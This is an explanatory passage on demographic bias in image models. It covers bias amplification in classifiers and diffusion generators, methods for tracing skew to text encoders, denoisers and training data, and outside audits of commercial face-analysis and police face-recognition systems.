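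### When a network exaggerates its data

Real photographs of men and women differ in ways that researchers can't fully control. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They took small pictures of objects and randomly assigned each kind of object to one of two classes, "positive" or "negative". They then inverted the colors of some pictures and treated these as one group and the rest as the other.

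The researchers set the bias exactly by inverting a share $1/2-\epsilon$ of the positive pictures and $1/2+\epsilon$ of the negative ones. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted. A network that recognises every object correctly will reproduce this bias, but one that uses inversion as a shortcut will exaggerate it. The researchers measured the exaggeration with a formula from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). Unlike an earlier measure, it separates the effect of the group on the predicted class from the reverse effect, and allows for groups of different sizes. They ran most experiments 20 times.

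The networks added no bias when the data were unbiased, but they amplified the bias in partly biased data. This amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until the data were close to completely biased. The amount of bias the method adds therefore depends on the data, so an auditor can't assume that an amount measured on one dataset will be the same on another.

Amplification also depended on the size of the network, and was lowest at intermediate depths and widths. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one has enough capacity to use both the object and the inversion. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, had a similar effect. The value that minimised amplification was almost three times the value that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may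 end up with more bias than necessary.

Amplification also varied with the amount of training. It was strongest early on, when the network had learned to detect inversion but not yet the objects. It then declined, with slight increases whenever the researchers reduced the learning rate. If two methods learn at different speeds, comparing them after the same number of steps may reflect how far each has progressed more than any lasting difference between them.

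To test the role of easy shortcuts, the researchers swapped the class and the group. The network now had to detect whether an image was inverted, and the type of object became the group. Early in training, this network reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group. Amplification rose as the group became easier to see. If the same holds for photographs of people, a recognition model should exaggerate stereotypes most when a person's gender is obvious and their occupation is not. But the experiments cover only two classes and two artificial groups.

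In some cases, a model may have to amplify bias to be as accurate as possible. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) describes amplification as a joint property of the data and the learning rule. It proves, for a simple family of models, that even the most accurate possible classifier can amplify bias when the pictures are less informative about the class than its overall frequency is. This resembles the case of the blurred cats, which a program that maximises accuracy should redraw as dogs.

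### Deeper diffusion models

The experiments on architecture so far concern recognition models. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, in which 41.7% of the faces are labelled male, to train image generators that take no prompts. They varied the number of encoding blocks (the stages that turn a picture into increasingly abstract features) and generated 10,000 faces.

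| Encoding blocks | Men among the generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 2, with many more parameters | 40.9% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

The share of men in the deepest model's output was 12.8 percentage points lower than in its training data. If each model produced 10,000 faces, sampling error is less than one point either way. The larger two-block model had about as many parameters as the six-block one but showed almost no amplification, so depth seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The same pattern appeared with handwritten sixes and nines in four different proportions.

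They explain it by comparing a diffusion model with a program that classifies a picture by a vote among similar training examples. In their account, greater depth has the same effect as counting more votes. If each of $k$ voters is a woman with probability $p$, and $k$ is odd, the probability of a female majority is

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

With $p = 58.3\%$, the share of women in CelebA, one vote gives 58.3% women, three give 62.4% and eleven give 71.5%. The last figure is close to the 71.1% women from the six-block model. But this calculation treats the voters as a random sample of the dataset. The faces most similar to a man's face are mostly men's, which should make men less likely to be outvoted, so the argument is less convincing for gender than for attributes that similar faces don't share.

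The measurements also need repeating. Hakemi and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between training seeds, so the drop from 37.2% to 30.4% between four and five blocks could be partly due to chance. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose large diffusion model reproduced CelebA more faithfully than their small one. The two findings may not actually conflict, because Zhang and colleagues made their networks wider, not deeper. An experiment that tested every combination of several depths and widths, with several seeds for each, could settle the question.

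### From small models to commercial ones

None of these experiments trained a full-size text-to-image generator from scratch on several datasets with several methods and seeds. Even OpenAI tested its filters on GLIDE instead of DALL·E 2. Auditors usually have to work with small models, and the results may not apply to full-size ones.

Hall and colleagues' results show why tests on small networks can fail to predict bias in a large one. If amplification falls and then rises with network size, an auditor who tests two small networks may see only the fall and predict that a large network will be fairer, when it will be worse. Testing at least three sizes would reveal some of these reversals. It also helps to check whether the effect of the data stays about the same at every size, since it may be stable even when the total skew isn't. If that effect changes sign or keeps shrinking, the small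 networks are a poor guide to the large one.

Outsiders can't run this experiment on many commercial generators, even at a small scale, because the companies keep the data and training recipe private. They can still test a proposed explanation. For example, Kim and colleagues suggest that rebalancing made FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 lean towards women. An outsider could train a small open model with and without rebalancing and see whether only the rebalanced version leans that way. Such a result would make the explanation plausible, but it wouldn't show that the companies used rebalancing.

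## Tracing the skew to parts of the model and to training examples

Retraining a full-size generator costs too much for most auditors, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to find the cause of a skew. An auditor with a copy of the model can measure or correct one part at a time, such as the text encoder. If the auditor also has the training images, they can estimate how the output would change without some of them.

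### Measuring gender in the encoded prompt

To measure the gender association in a prompt's embedding, an auditor encodes a neutral prompt, such as "a surgeon", and the same prompt with "male" or "female" added. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$b = \cos(e_{\text{neutral}}, e_{\text{male}}) - \cos(e_{\text{neutral}}, e_{\text{female}}).$$

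If $b$ is positive, the neutral prompt is closer to the male one.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRT2V*, built a score of this kind for 16 occupations and generated 100 videos for each of four. "CEO" and "doctor" leaned male in the encoder and produced mostly men, while "nurse" and "teacher" leaned female and produced mostly women. They conclude that bias in text-to-video models comes primarily from the encoder. A match across four occupations is weak evidence for that, because an encoder and a denoiser trained on similar web pictures would probably share the same stereotypes.

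To follow gender through the whole process, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took captions containing the word "person" and replaced it with "man" or "woman". They started the three versions of each prompt from the same noise, then compared the embeddings and the denoiser's final output, a compressed picture. For 418 captions from one collection, the average similarities were:

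| Model | Stage | Neutral and masculine | Neutral and feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Encoded prompt | 0.931 | 0.909 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Denoiser's output | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Encoded prompt | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Denoiser's output | 0.790 | 0.767 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one at both stages, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding. But the gap in the encoded prompt is 11 times smaller in version 2.0 of the model than in version 1.4, while the gaps in the output are nearly the same. This could mean that the denoiser in version 2.0 adds most of the bias.

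The skew that the denoiser appears to add could also be an effect of scale. The encoder in version 2.0 gives all three prompts nearly identical embeddings, so even a gap of 0.002 may matter. If distance is 1 minus the similarity, the feminine prompt in version 2.0 is 11% further from the neutral prompt than the masculine one is. The pictures differ by the same 11%, so by this measure the denoiser adds no skew.

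The same problem affects *LightFair*'s finding that the denoiser amplifies the encoder's bias. For six occupations, the difference between the male and female similarities was larger among embeddings of the generated pictures than among embeddings of the prompts. But pictures and prompts may not be spread out equally in the embedding space, so a larger difference doesn't necessarily mean more bias. In a second test, covering 80 occupations with 500 pictures of each, the generated pictures were more skewed the further an occupation's embedding leaned towards pictures of one gender. But Stable Diffusion also generated the male and female reference pictures, so this test doesn't measure the encoder alone.

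### Correcting one part at a time

A stronger test corrects one part and leaves the other unchanged. *LightFair* fine-tuned the encoder until each occupation's embedding was about equally far from pictures of men and of women, and kept the original denoiser. The gender-bias score (lower is fairer) fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1.

Changing the encoder can therefore remove more than half of the measured bias, but this doesn't show that the encoder caused that much of it. A corrected embedding can also compensate for a bias in the denoiser, just as adding "female" to a prompt would. A new system prompt may work similarly, since Park and colleagues suggest that such instructions shift the text representations that guide the picture.

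*Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, from July 2026, argues for correcting both the encoder and the denoiser, because correcting only the encoder gives the denoiser unfamiliar input, and correcting only the denoiser leaves it receiving a biased embedding for "nurse". The paper's method, CO-ALIGN, adjusts the encoder first and then the denoiser, so that "nurse" becomes equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse" in both.

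The paper compared CO-ALIGN with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 500 pictures for each of four occupations. These are some of the results for gender, where a lower discrepancy is fairer:

| Part corrected | Method | Gender discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 0.564 |
| Encoder | Fine-tuning | 0.050 |
| Denoiser | DiffLens | 0.046 |
| Denoiser | UCE | 0.412 |
| Both | CO-ALIGN | 0.032 |

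Correcting the encoder alone removes 91% of the discrepancy, and the best correction to the denoiser alone removes 92%. These effects overlap, like those of the data and the method in the invented surgeon generator. An auditor would blame the encoder after trying only fine-tuning, or the denoiser after trying only DiffLens. UCE's result shows that a weak correction can also mislead an auditor by making a part of the model seem not to contribute to the skew.

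The evidence for entanglement therefore comes more from whether the pictures still make sense than from gender balance. Several methods that correct one part, including the fine-tuning in the table, produced more pictures that a vision-language model couldn't recognise as the requested occupation. CO-ALIGN produced 88% fewer of these than the original model.

An auditor can also test when the encoded prompt has its effect by switching to a corrected embedding partway through denoising. In *LightFair*'s tests, the correction worked if it began within roughly the first quarter of denoising. If it began near the end, the bias was about as strong as in the original model, because the person's gender was already visible.

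### Where a bias is and where it came from

A bias found in the encoder or the denoiser can still come from the training data, because both learn from data. Zhong and colleagues attribute the encoder's associations to imbalanced pictures and captions, and the Concept Graphs paper calls training data the major root cause. Retraining experiments by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues support this view for CLIP, because balancing its data weakened its associations between gender and occupations.

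Two encoders could place "surgeon" equally close to "male surgeon" for different reasons. One might have learned from captions in which most surgeons were men and reproduced that association accurately. The other might have learned from nearly balanced captions, with a training objective that exaggerated a small imbalance. Both would get the same score on the embedding test, and the same correction might fix both. An auditor would have to examine the captions or retrain the encoders on different ones to tell the two causes apart.

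### Estimating the effect of missing examples

Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. For a demographic skew, it has three steps:

1. Define the property to explain, $F$, such as the share of women in 1,000 pictures of surgeons.
2. Estimate how $F$ would change if a training example or group of examples were missing.
3. Retrain without some of the groups and compare the real changes with the estimates.

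Most early work used accuracy or training error as $F$. *DIVINE* (2021) proposed using a measure of group fairness instead, so that the scores would identify examples that make a model less fair. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) estimates the effect of changing an example's group, label or features instead of removing it, which is closer to some real repairs, such as changing the caption "female engineer" to "engineer".

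The obvious way to measure one example's effect is to retrain without it, but this takes a separate training run for every example. An influence function avoids retraining, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, by calculating how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more. Running that calculation in reverse gives an estimate for removal. With $n$ examples, removing example $i$ changes $F$ by about

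$$\Delta F_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i .$$

Here $\nabla L_i$ measures how the model's error on example $i$ changes with each weight, and $\nabla F$ measures how $F$ changes. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the error over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It has one row and one column for every weight, so for a generator with 274 million weights it would have about 75 quadrillion entries.

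A method called TRAK makes the calculation manageable by compressing each list of responses at random, for example to 32,768 numbers. If $\phi_i$ is the compressed version of $\nabla L_i$, $\gamma$ is the compressed version of $\nabla F$, and the rows of $\Phi$ are all the $\phi_i$, then the score is

$$\tau_i = \phi_i^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top}\Phi + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\gamma ,$$

where the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The matrix now has about a billion entries. Averaging over several models makes the scores more reliable, and a typical run uses 100 models, each trained on half the data.

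TRAK is not well suited to tracing the share of women in a model's output back to training pictures. The share comes from running the sampler many times and counting labels, so there is no simple way to calculate the gradient $\nabla F$. Versions of TRAK for diffusion models instead use a measure such as the denoiser's error on each generated picture, and an auditor can average the resulting scores. But a training picture that helps the model reproduce one picture of a woman doesn't necessarily make it draw women more often.

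Shapley values, the averages used earlier to divide a skew between data and method, avoid this problem because calculating them requires only the value of $F$ for each model. Here they divide the skew among contributors, each of whom supplied a group of the training pictures. With 50 contributors, an exact calculation would require a model for every combination of contributors, or $2^{50}$ models (about a quadrillion), so researchers train models on a sample of combinations and fit the Shapley values to the results.

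### A test with celebrity faces

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, tested these methods on demographic diversity. They trained a generator on 895 photographs of 50 celebrities and treated each celebrity as a contributor. A program sorted 1,024 generated faces into 20 clusters of similar pictures, and the researchers measured how evenly the faces were spread:

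$$F = -\sum_{k=1}^{20} p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of faces in cluster $k$. The researchers treat the clusters as demographic groups, although similar hair or backgrounds could also bring faces together.

To save time, they removed about three quarters of the generator's weights and briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on each combination of celebrities, instead of training from scratch. They then checked each method on 100 new combinations of 25 celebrities. For each combination, they added up the celebrities' scores and trained a full model from scratch. A rank correlation of 100% would mean the summed scores put the combinations in exactly the right order of diversity.

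| Method | Rank correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, trained from scratch | 28.6% |
| Shapley values, smaller fine-tuned model | 26.3% |
| Similarity of pixels, closest match | 21.7% |
| TRAK | 3.2% |
| Removing one celebrity at a time and retraining | −1.2% |
| D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK | −27.2% |

The Shapley values did best, but they still predicted diversity poorly, only slightly better than a comparison of pixels did. Training from scratch gave almost the same result, so the shortcut isn't the main reason for the poor predictions. Training from scratch took 10.4 days on eight graphics processors, while the shortcut took less than a day.

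A more likely reason is that how much each celebrity adds to diversity depends on which others are in the training set. The first celebrity from a rare cluster adds more than the tenth, so no single score can be right for every combination. When the researchers removed the 20 celebrities with the highest Shapley values and retrained, diversity fell by 7.8%, compared with 6.6% when they removed the 20 chosen by pixel similarity.

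Chance in training also limits these predictions. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that an attribution method should predict the whole range of results across training runs. Some training examples change that range without changing the average. If removing a website's pictures left the average share of women at 12% but made the share vary more between runs, a method that predicts only the average would miss the effect.

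### Removing a whole group

An auditor usually wants to know how a group of pictures affected the model, such as those from one website or those with a certain kind of caption. Adding up the scores of individual pictures can give the wrong answer, as in the diversity test. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes the finished generator to "unlearn" the group while preserving what it learned from the other pictures. It then compares how well a given picture fits the original and altered models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this was about 100 times faster than retraining the model without each group.

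The groups in these tests were kinds of object and styles of art. To study a demographic skew, an auditor could generate pictures with the altered model and count the women, but Murata and colleagues didn't test this. Their method also assumes that no picture belongs to two groups, but a picture of a female surgeon belongs with both women and surgeons. The retrained Stable Diffusion models they used for comparison started from a model that had already finished its main training. That training may have included similar pictures, so the comparison probably understates the effect of leaving the group out from the beginning.

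Other recent methods score individual pictures with less computation. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) train a small program to reproduce the rankings of a slower method, but the program also reproduces that method's mistakes. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of the generated and training pictures without using the model. Two generators trained on the same data would therefore get the same scores for the same output picture, so this method can't show whether their training methods used the data differently.

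### A skew spread over millions of pictures

Suppose the invented generator learned from a million pictures of surgeons, of which 300,000 show women. Removing one picture of a man raises the share of women by 0.00003 percentage points, far too little for any retraining experiment to detect. Raising the share from 30% to 35% means removing about 143,000 pictures of men, or about a fifth of them. One random fifth would probably work as well as another, because the skew comes from the overall proportion rather than any particular picture. If the pictures of men are interchangeable, they all have the same tiny Shapley value, and the auditor learns no more from those values than from counting the pictures.

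Small errors can also add up if they affect every picture in the same way. If a method overstates the effect of each man's picture by 0.00001 points, the total for all 700,000 will be wrong by 7 points. Random errors would mostly cancel out.

Attribution is more useful when a few training examples cause most of the bias. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) studied a model that labels celebrity faces as old or young. The training data had too many old men and young women, so the model could use gender as a clue to age. The researchers used TRAK to estimate how each training photograph affected accuracy for each group in a separate set of labelled photographs. They gave more weight to groups with more errors, removed the training photographs whose overall effect was harmful and retrained the model.

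D3M raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.7% to 75.6%. Balancing the groups by discarding photographs gave only 68.5%, even though it removed 2.4 times as many photographs. This is good evidence that the choice of photographs mattered, not just the number from each group. Giving more weight to photographs from small groups also reached 75.6%, but unlike D3M, that method needs group labels for the whole training set.

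### Comparing how two methods use the same data

An example that harms one model may not harm another, because its effect depends on how the model learns. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, use this dependence to compare two training methods on the same data. For each method, they train many models on random parts of the data and record the results for a test picture $x$. They then find weights $\theta_x$ that predict the result from the list of training examples included:

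$$\text{result for } x \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{included}} \theta_{x,i}.$$

A large weight means that the method relies heavily on that training example when it classifies $x$. The researchers scale the two methods' lists of weights to the same length and subtract from the first list the part that points in the same direction as the second:

$$\theta_x^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta_x^{(1)} - \operatorname{proj}_{\theta_x^{(2)}}\theta_x^{(1)} .$$

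The remainder describes how the first method uses the data differently. The researchers look for test pictures with similar remainders, guess what those pictures have in common, and add that feature to other pictures to see whether it changes the models' answers. This last step matters most, because people looking at a group of pictures can easily see patterns that the models don't use.

In one comparison, some models learned to distinguish land birds from water birds after pretraining on ImageNet, while others were trained from scratch. Adding a human face to the background raised the pretrained models' confidence in "land bird" by 4% and lowered the other models' confidence by 1%. Adding a yellow patch lowered the pretrained models' confidence by 4% and raised the other models' confidence by 12%.

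*ModelDiff* treats the earlier training on ImageNet as part of the algorithm, but ImageNet is also data, so the reliance on faces may come from its photographs. Checking this would require repeating the earlier training with different photographs. An auditor could use *ModelDiff*'s approach to find out why two face-recognition systems trained on the same photographs make different errors on women. The approach requires training many models with each method, which is practical for small classifiers but not for a large image generator.

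## Testing a commercial face-analysis system from outside

Companies that sell face analysis usually keep the model and its training pictures private. A customer sends a photograph and receives an answer. An auditor with the same access can't retrain the model or correct its parts, but can choose which photographs to send.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, did this with services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that label a face as male or female. Two standard test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a good overall score could hide poor results for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used a dermatologists' scale to divide them into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable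 Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The table gives the share of faces that each service labelled wrongly:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |

In the first audit, every service was least accurate for darker-skinned women. Darker skin wasn't always associated with more errors, since Face++ was about as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men.

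All three companies released new versions after the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in 2018. This suggests that publicity pushed the three named companies to act, but it doesn't show what had caused the errors, because Microsoft and IBM each changed the data and the method at the same time. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier, and IBM said its new service used different training data and different recognition capabilities.

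### Changing the skin tone in a photograph

The audits showed a disparity between groups but could not show that dark skin caused it, because skin tone in photographs is correlated with hair, make-up, lighting, pose and camera. The portraits of parliamentarians have similar poses, lighting and resolution, which removes some of these differences, but the subjects' hairstyles still differ.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested whether skin tone itself was responsible. Most of them worked at IBM, and they tested IBM's updated service on a close copy of the parliament set. The service classified gender correctly for 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 98.5% of lighter-skinned women.

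The researchers separated each picture's brightness from its colour. Because light and dark skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, they could change skin tone by changing brightness alone. One method shifted the picture's brightness until the most common brightness value in the skin reached a new level. A slower method reshaped the whole range of skin brightness to match a target, and its results looked more realistic. The service returned a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), so the researchers could detect changes too small to alter the label.

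Lightening the darker-skinned women's faces changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of them with the first method and 76.6% with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is true of the average picture, but the disparity comes only from the pictures that the service got wrong. The service mislabelled about 35 of the 212 darker-skinned women, and lightening their faces with the more realistic method corrected nine of these errors, or roughly a quarter. Those nine women are about 4% of the group, while the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was 16 points. Skin brightness could therefore account for some of the gap, but most of it must have another cause.

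The experiment also can't undo all of a camera's effects on how dark skin appears, because brightening an underexposed photograph won't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

Hair length was the next suspect. About 72% of the darker-skinned women in the set had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women, and the service was less accurate for short-haired women in both groups:

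| Hair | Darker-skinned women labelled correctly | Lighter-skinned women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

These figures imply a gap of about 15 points between the two groups. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair too, the gap would be about 11 points. Hair length therefore explains roughly 4 points. (The calculation is only approximate, because the table implies an accuracy of 95% for lighter-skinned women instead of the reported 98.5%.)

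Muthukumar and colleagues also cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers to label the cropped faces. The gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was still 14 to 20 points. A classifier can therefore produce such a gap without seeing hair, though IBM's service may have used hair when it was visible.

Finally, the researchers searched for the smallest part of a face that would still get the same label. For women, this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suggest that a classifier trained on celebrities learns to expect make-up and European facial features. They had to run this search on a simpler network of their own because IBM's service gave them no access to its internal calculations. The search therefore offers a plausible explanation for the commercial system's errors but does not measure them.

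### Generating matched faces

Editing photographs works for changing skin brightness, but changing hair or age convincingly is much harder. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) instead uses StyleGAN2 to generate groups of faces that differ in chosen features but are otherwise as similar as possible.

They started with 5,000 generated faces and had people rate features such as skin tone, hair length, age and gender. From the ratings they found, for each feature $k$, the direction $n_k$ in the generator's latent space along which that feature changes most clearly. Moving along the direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers adjusted each direction. To change feature $j$, they moved a face from $z$ to

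$$z' = z + \alpha v_j, \qquad\text{where } v_j \cdot n_k = 0 \text{ for every other feature } k.$$

The condition means that the move doesn't change the other features, according to the fitted directions. The researchers made 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People then rated the faces, and the researchers used these ratings as the correct labels because the generator didn't always produce what they intended. They discarded ambiguous and artificial-looking faces and, for the main comparison, children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

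The team, which included researchers at Amazon Web Services, chose not to test commercial services because a company can change its product without notice. They trained two gender classifiers of their own, one on CelebA and one on a more balanced collection, FairFace. On portraits of parliamentarians, both had the familiar pattern of more errors for darker-skinned women. On the matched faces, changing skin tone had no consistent effect. To estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed, the researchers fitted

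$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ records whether a face has feature $j$. Gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age all had clear effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

Balakrishnan and colleagues think the parliament portraits made a bias related to hair length look like a bias against dark-skinned women. They would correct it by adding training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Muthukumar and colleagues agree that skin tone is not the main cause, but their results on cropped faces are evidence that hair does not explain the whole gap. The two teams tested different classifiers, so each could be right about the ones it tested.

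The generated faces also have biases. StyleGAN2 was trained on the same mostly white collection as the generator in PULSE, and it tended to produce white faces unless the researchers steered it elsewhere. If its dark-skinned faces have the facial structure it learned from white people, the test will miss any errors caused by African facial features. The generator also made changes the researchers hadn't intended. It often added beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why longer hair didn't cause more errors for men. It tended to give dark-skinned women earrings, which the researchers noticed only after collecting the ratings. If the classifiers associate earrings with women, the earrings would have made dark-skinned women easier to label and could have hidden a real effect of skin tone.

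The same approach can test systems that match faces. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human judgements, some about whether two pictures show the same person. An auditor needs these identity judgements because a generated face has no real identity to check against.

### Labelling everything else in the picture

A third approach keeps real, unedited photographs and records as much about them as possible. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset Sony AI built for this purpose. It contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. Participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. Other labels cover hair, skin tone, pose, lighting, camera and the visible parts of the body.

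The researchers ran publicly available models on the pictures, then used regression and decision trees to find which labels went with errors. This suggested more specific explanations for several disparities:

| Task | Group with worse results | Feature linked to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces (RetinaFace) | People who use he/him | No visible hair, often because of baldness |
| Marking the parts of a face | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |
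| Checking whether two faces match | People who use she/her | More varied hairstyles |

The labels also helped explain why two test sets gave opposite results. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but more accurate for lighter skin on another collection, FACET. One detector, Faster R-CNN, made more errors when parts of the body were hidden. Among FHIBE pictures with most of the body visible, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. An auditor with only one of these collections, and no record of what was hidden, might have attributed the difference in accuracy to skin tone.

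These diagnoses are weaker than they sound, because the researchers didn't change people's hairstyles or how much of their bodies was visible. An unlabelled feature could be responsible, and a smaller set of pictures is also less likely to produce a statistically significant difference. An auditor could test the hairstyle explanation by generating pictures of the same woman with different hairstyles.

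Even if the software fails more often on women because they change their hair more often, it still serves them worse. The finding suggests making the model more robust to changes of hair, but it doesn't show whether the model failed because its training data had too few such changes or because of how it learned from them.

### Evidence about training data from NIST

Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial face-recognition model was trained on, but they may know where its developer is based. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated 189 algorithms from 99 developers on photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from government databases. Many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches between Asian or African American faces as between white ones. But some algorithms developed in East Asia showed no such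 large difference between East Asian and white faces.

NIST used the same photographs for every algorithm, so poor photographs can't fully explain the usual gap. Some algorithms could tell East Asian faces apart, so the gap can't be fully explained by those faces being inherently harder to distinguish either. Developers in East Asia probably trained on more East Asian faces, and Gwilliam and colleagues' retraining experiments show that such a difference in data can have a large effect.

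But developers in different regions differ in more than their training pictures. A company in China may also test each version of its software on Chinese faces and keep the version that does best. Two companies with identical training data could then end up with different models. NIST didn't examine the training data and presents the connection as a possibility. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a more recent summary, lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of extra false matches. It links missed matches more closely to photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height.

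NIST still finds large gaps between demographic groups. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a database for people who aren't in it. In one example, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. In another comparison, West African women had about 19 times the East European rate.

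Part of this difference comes from the database. If the software compares a photograph with $N$ others and each comparison has a small probability $m$ of a false match, the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-m)^N \approx Nm .$$

A search has more chances of a false match when the database contains more people who resemble the person searched for. NIST's database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, and each group has about the same number of pictures per person, dividing by the size of each group reduces the ratio of 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio of 19 to about 50. The two gaps are then almost the same size. NIST warns that its search results don't carry over to other databases, and not every algorithm works by making $N$ separate comparisons.

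### How the match threshold changes the disparity

If $s$ is the similarity score of a pair of pictures and $T$ is the match threshold, the two error rates for group $g$ are

$$\text{false matches}_g = P(s \ge T \mid \text{different people}),\qquad \text{misses}_g = P(s < T \mid \text{same person}).$$

Operators normally use one threshold for everyone. If one group's scores tend to be higher, that group gets more false matches and fewer misses. Gender classifiers have a similar threshold. At the usual 0.5, Balakrishnan and colleagues' classifiers made most of their errors on women, but a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall.

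The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested for demographic bias in the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody pictures, with roughly 30,000 for each sex within each of three ethnic groups. Because the groups were about the same size, Black women's error rate could not be inflated by a larger number of Black women in the database.

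With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. The next table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the share that returned at least one wrong person when the person searched for was not:

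| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

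At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a wrong person about 100 times as often as searches for white women. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduced that ratio to about 5 but widened the gap between the two rates from about 10 percentage points to 57, so many more Black women in the database could come under suspicion. An auditor who publishes only the ratio would make the more harmful setting look fairer. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise, since the study included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women rests on very few errors.

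At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. At 0.80, all three figures were between 98.7% and 99.4%. The operator's choice of threshold therefore affects both the size of the disparity and the kind of error, even when the model and its training data stay the same. The threshold can't explain why the groups' scores differ.

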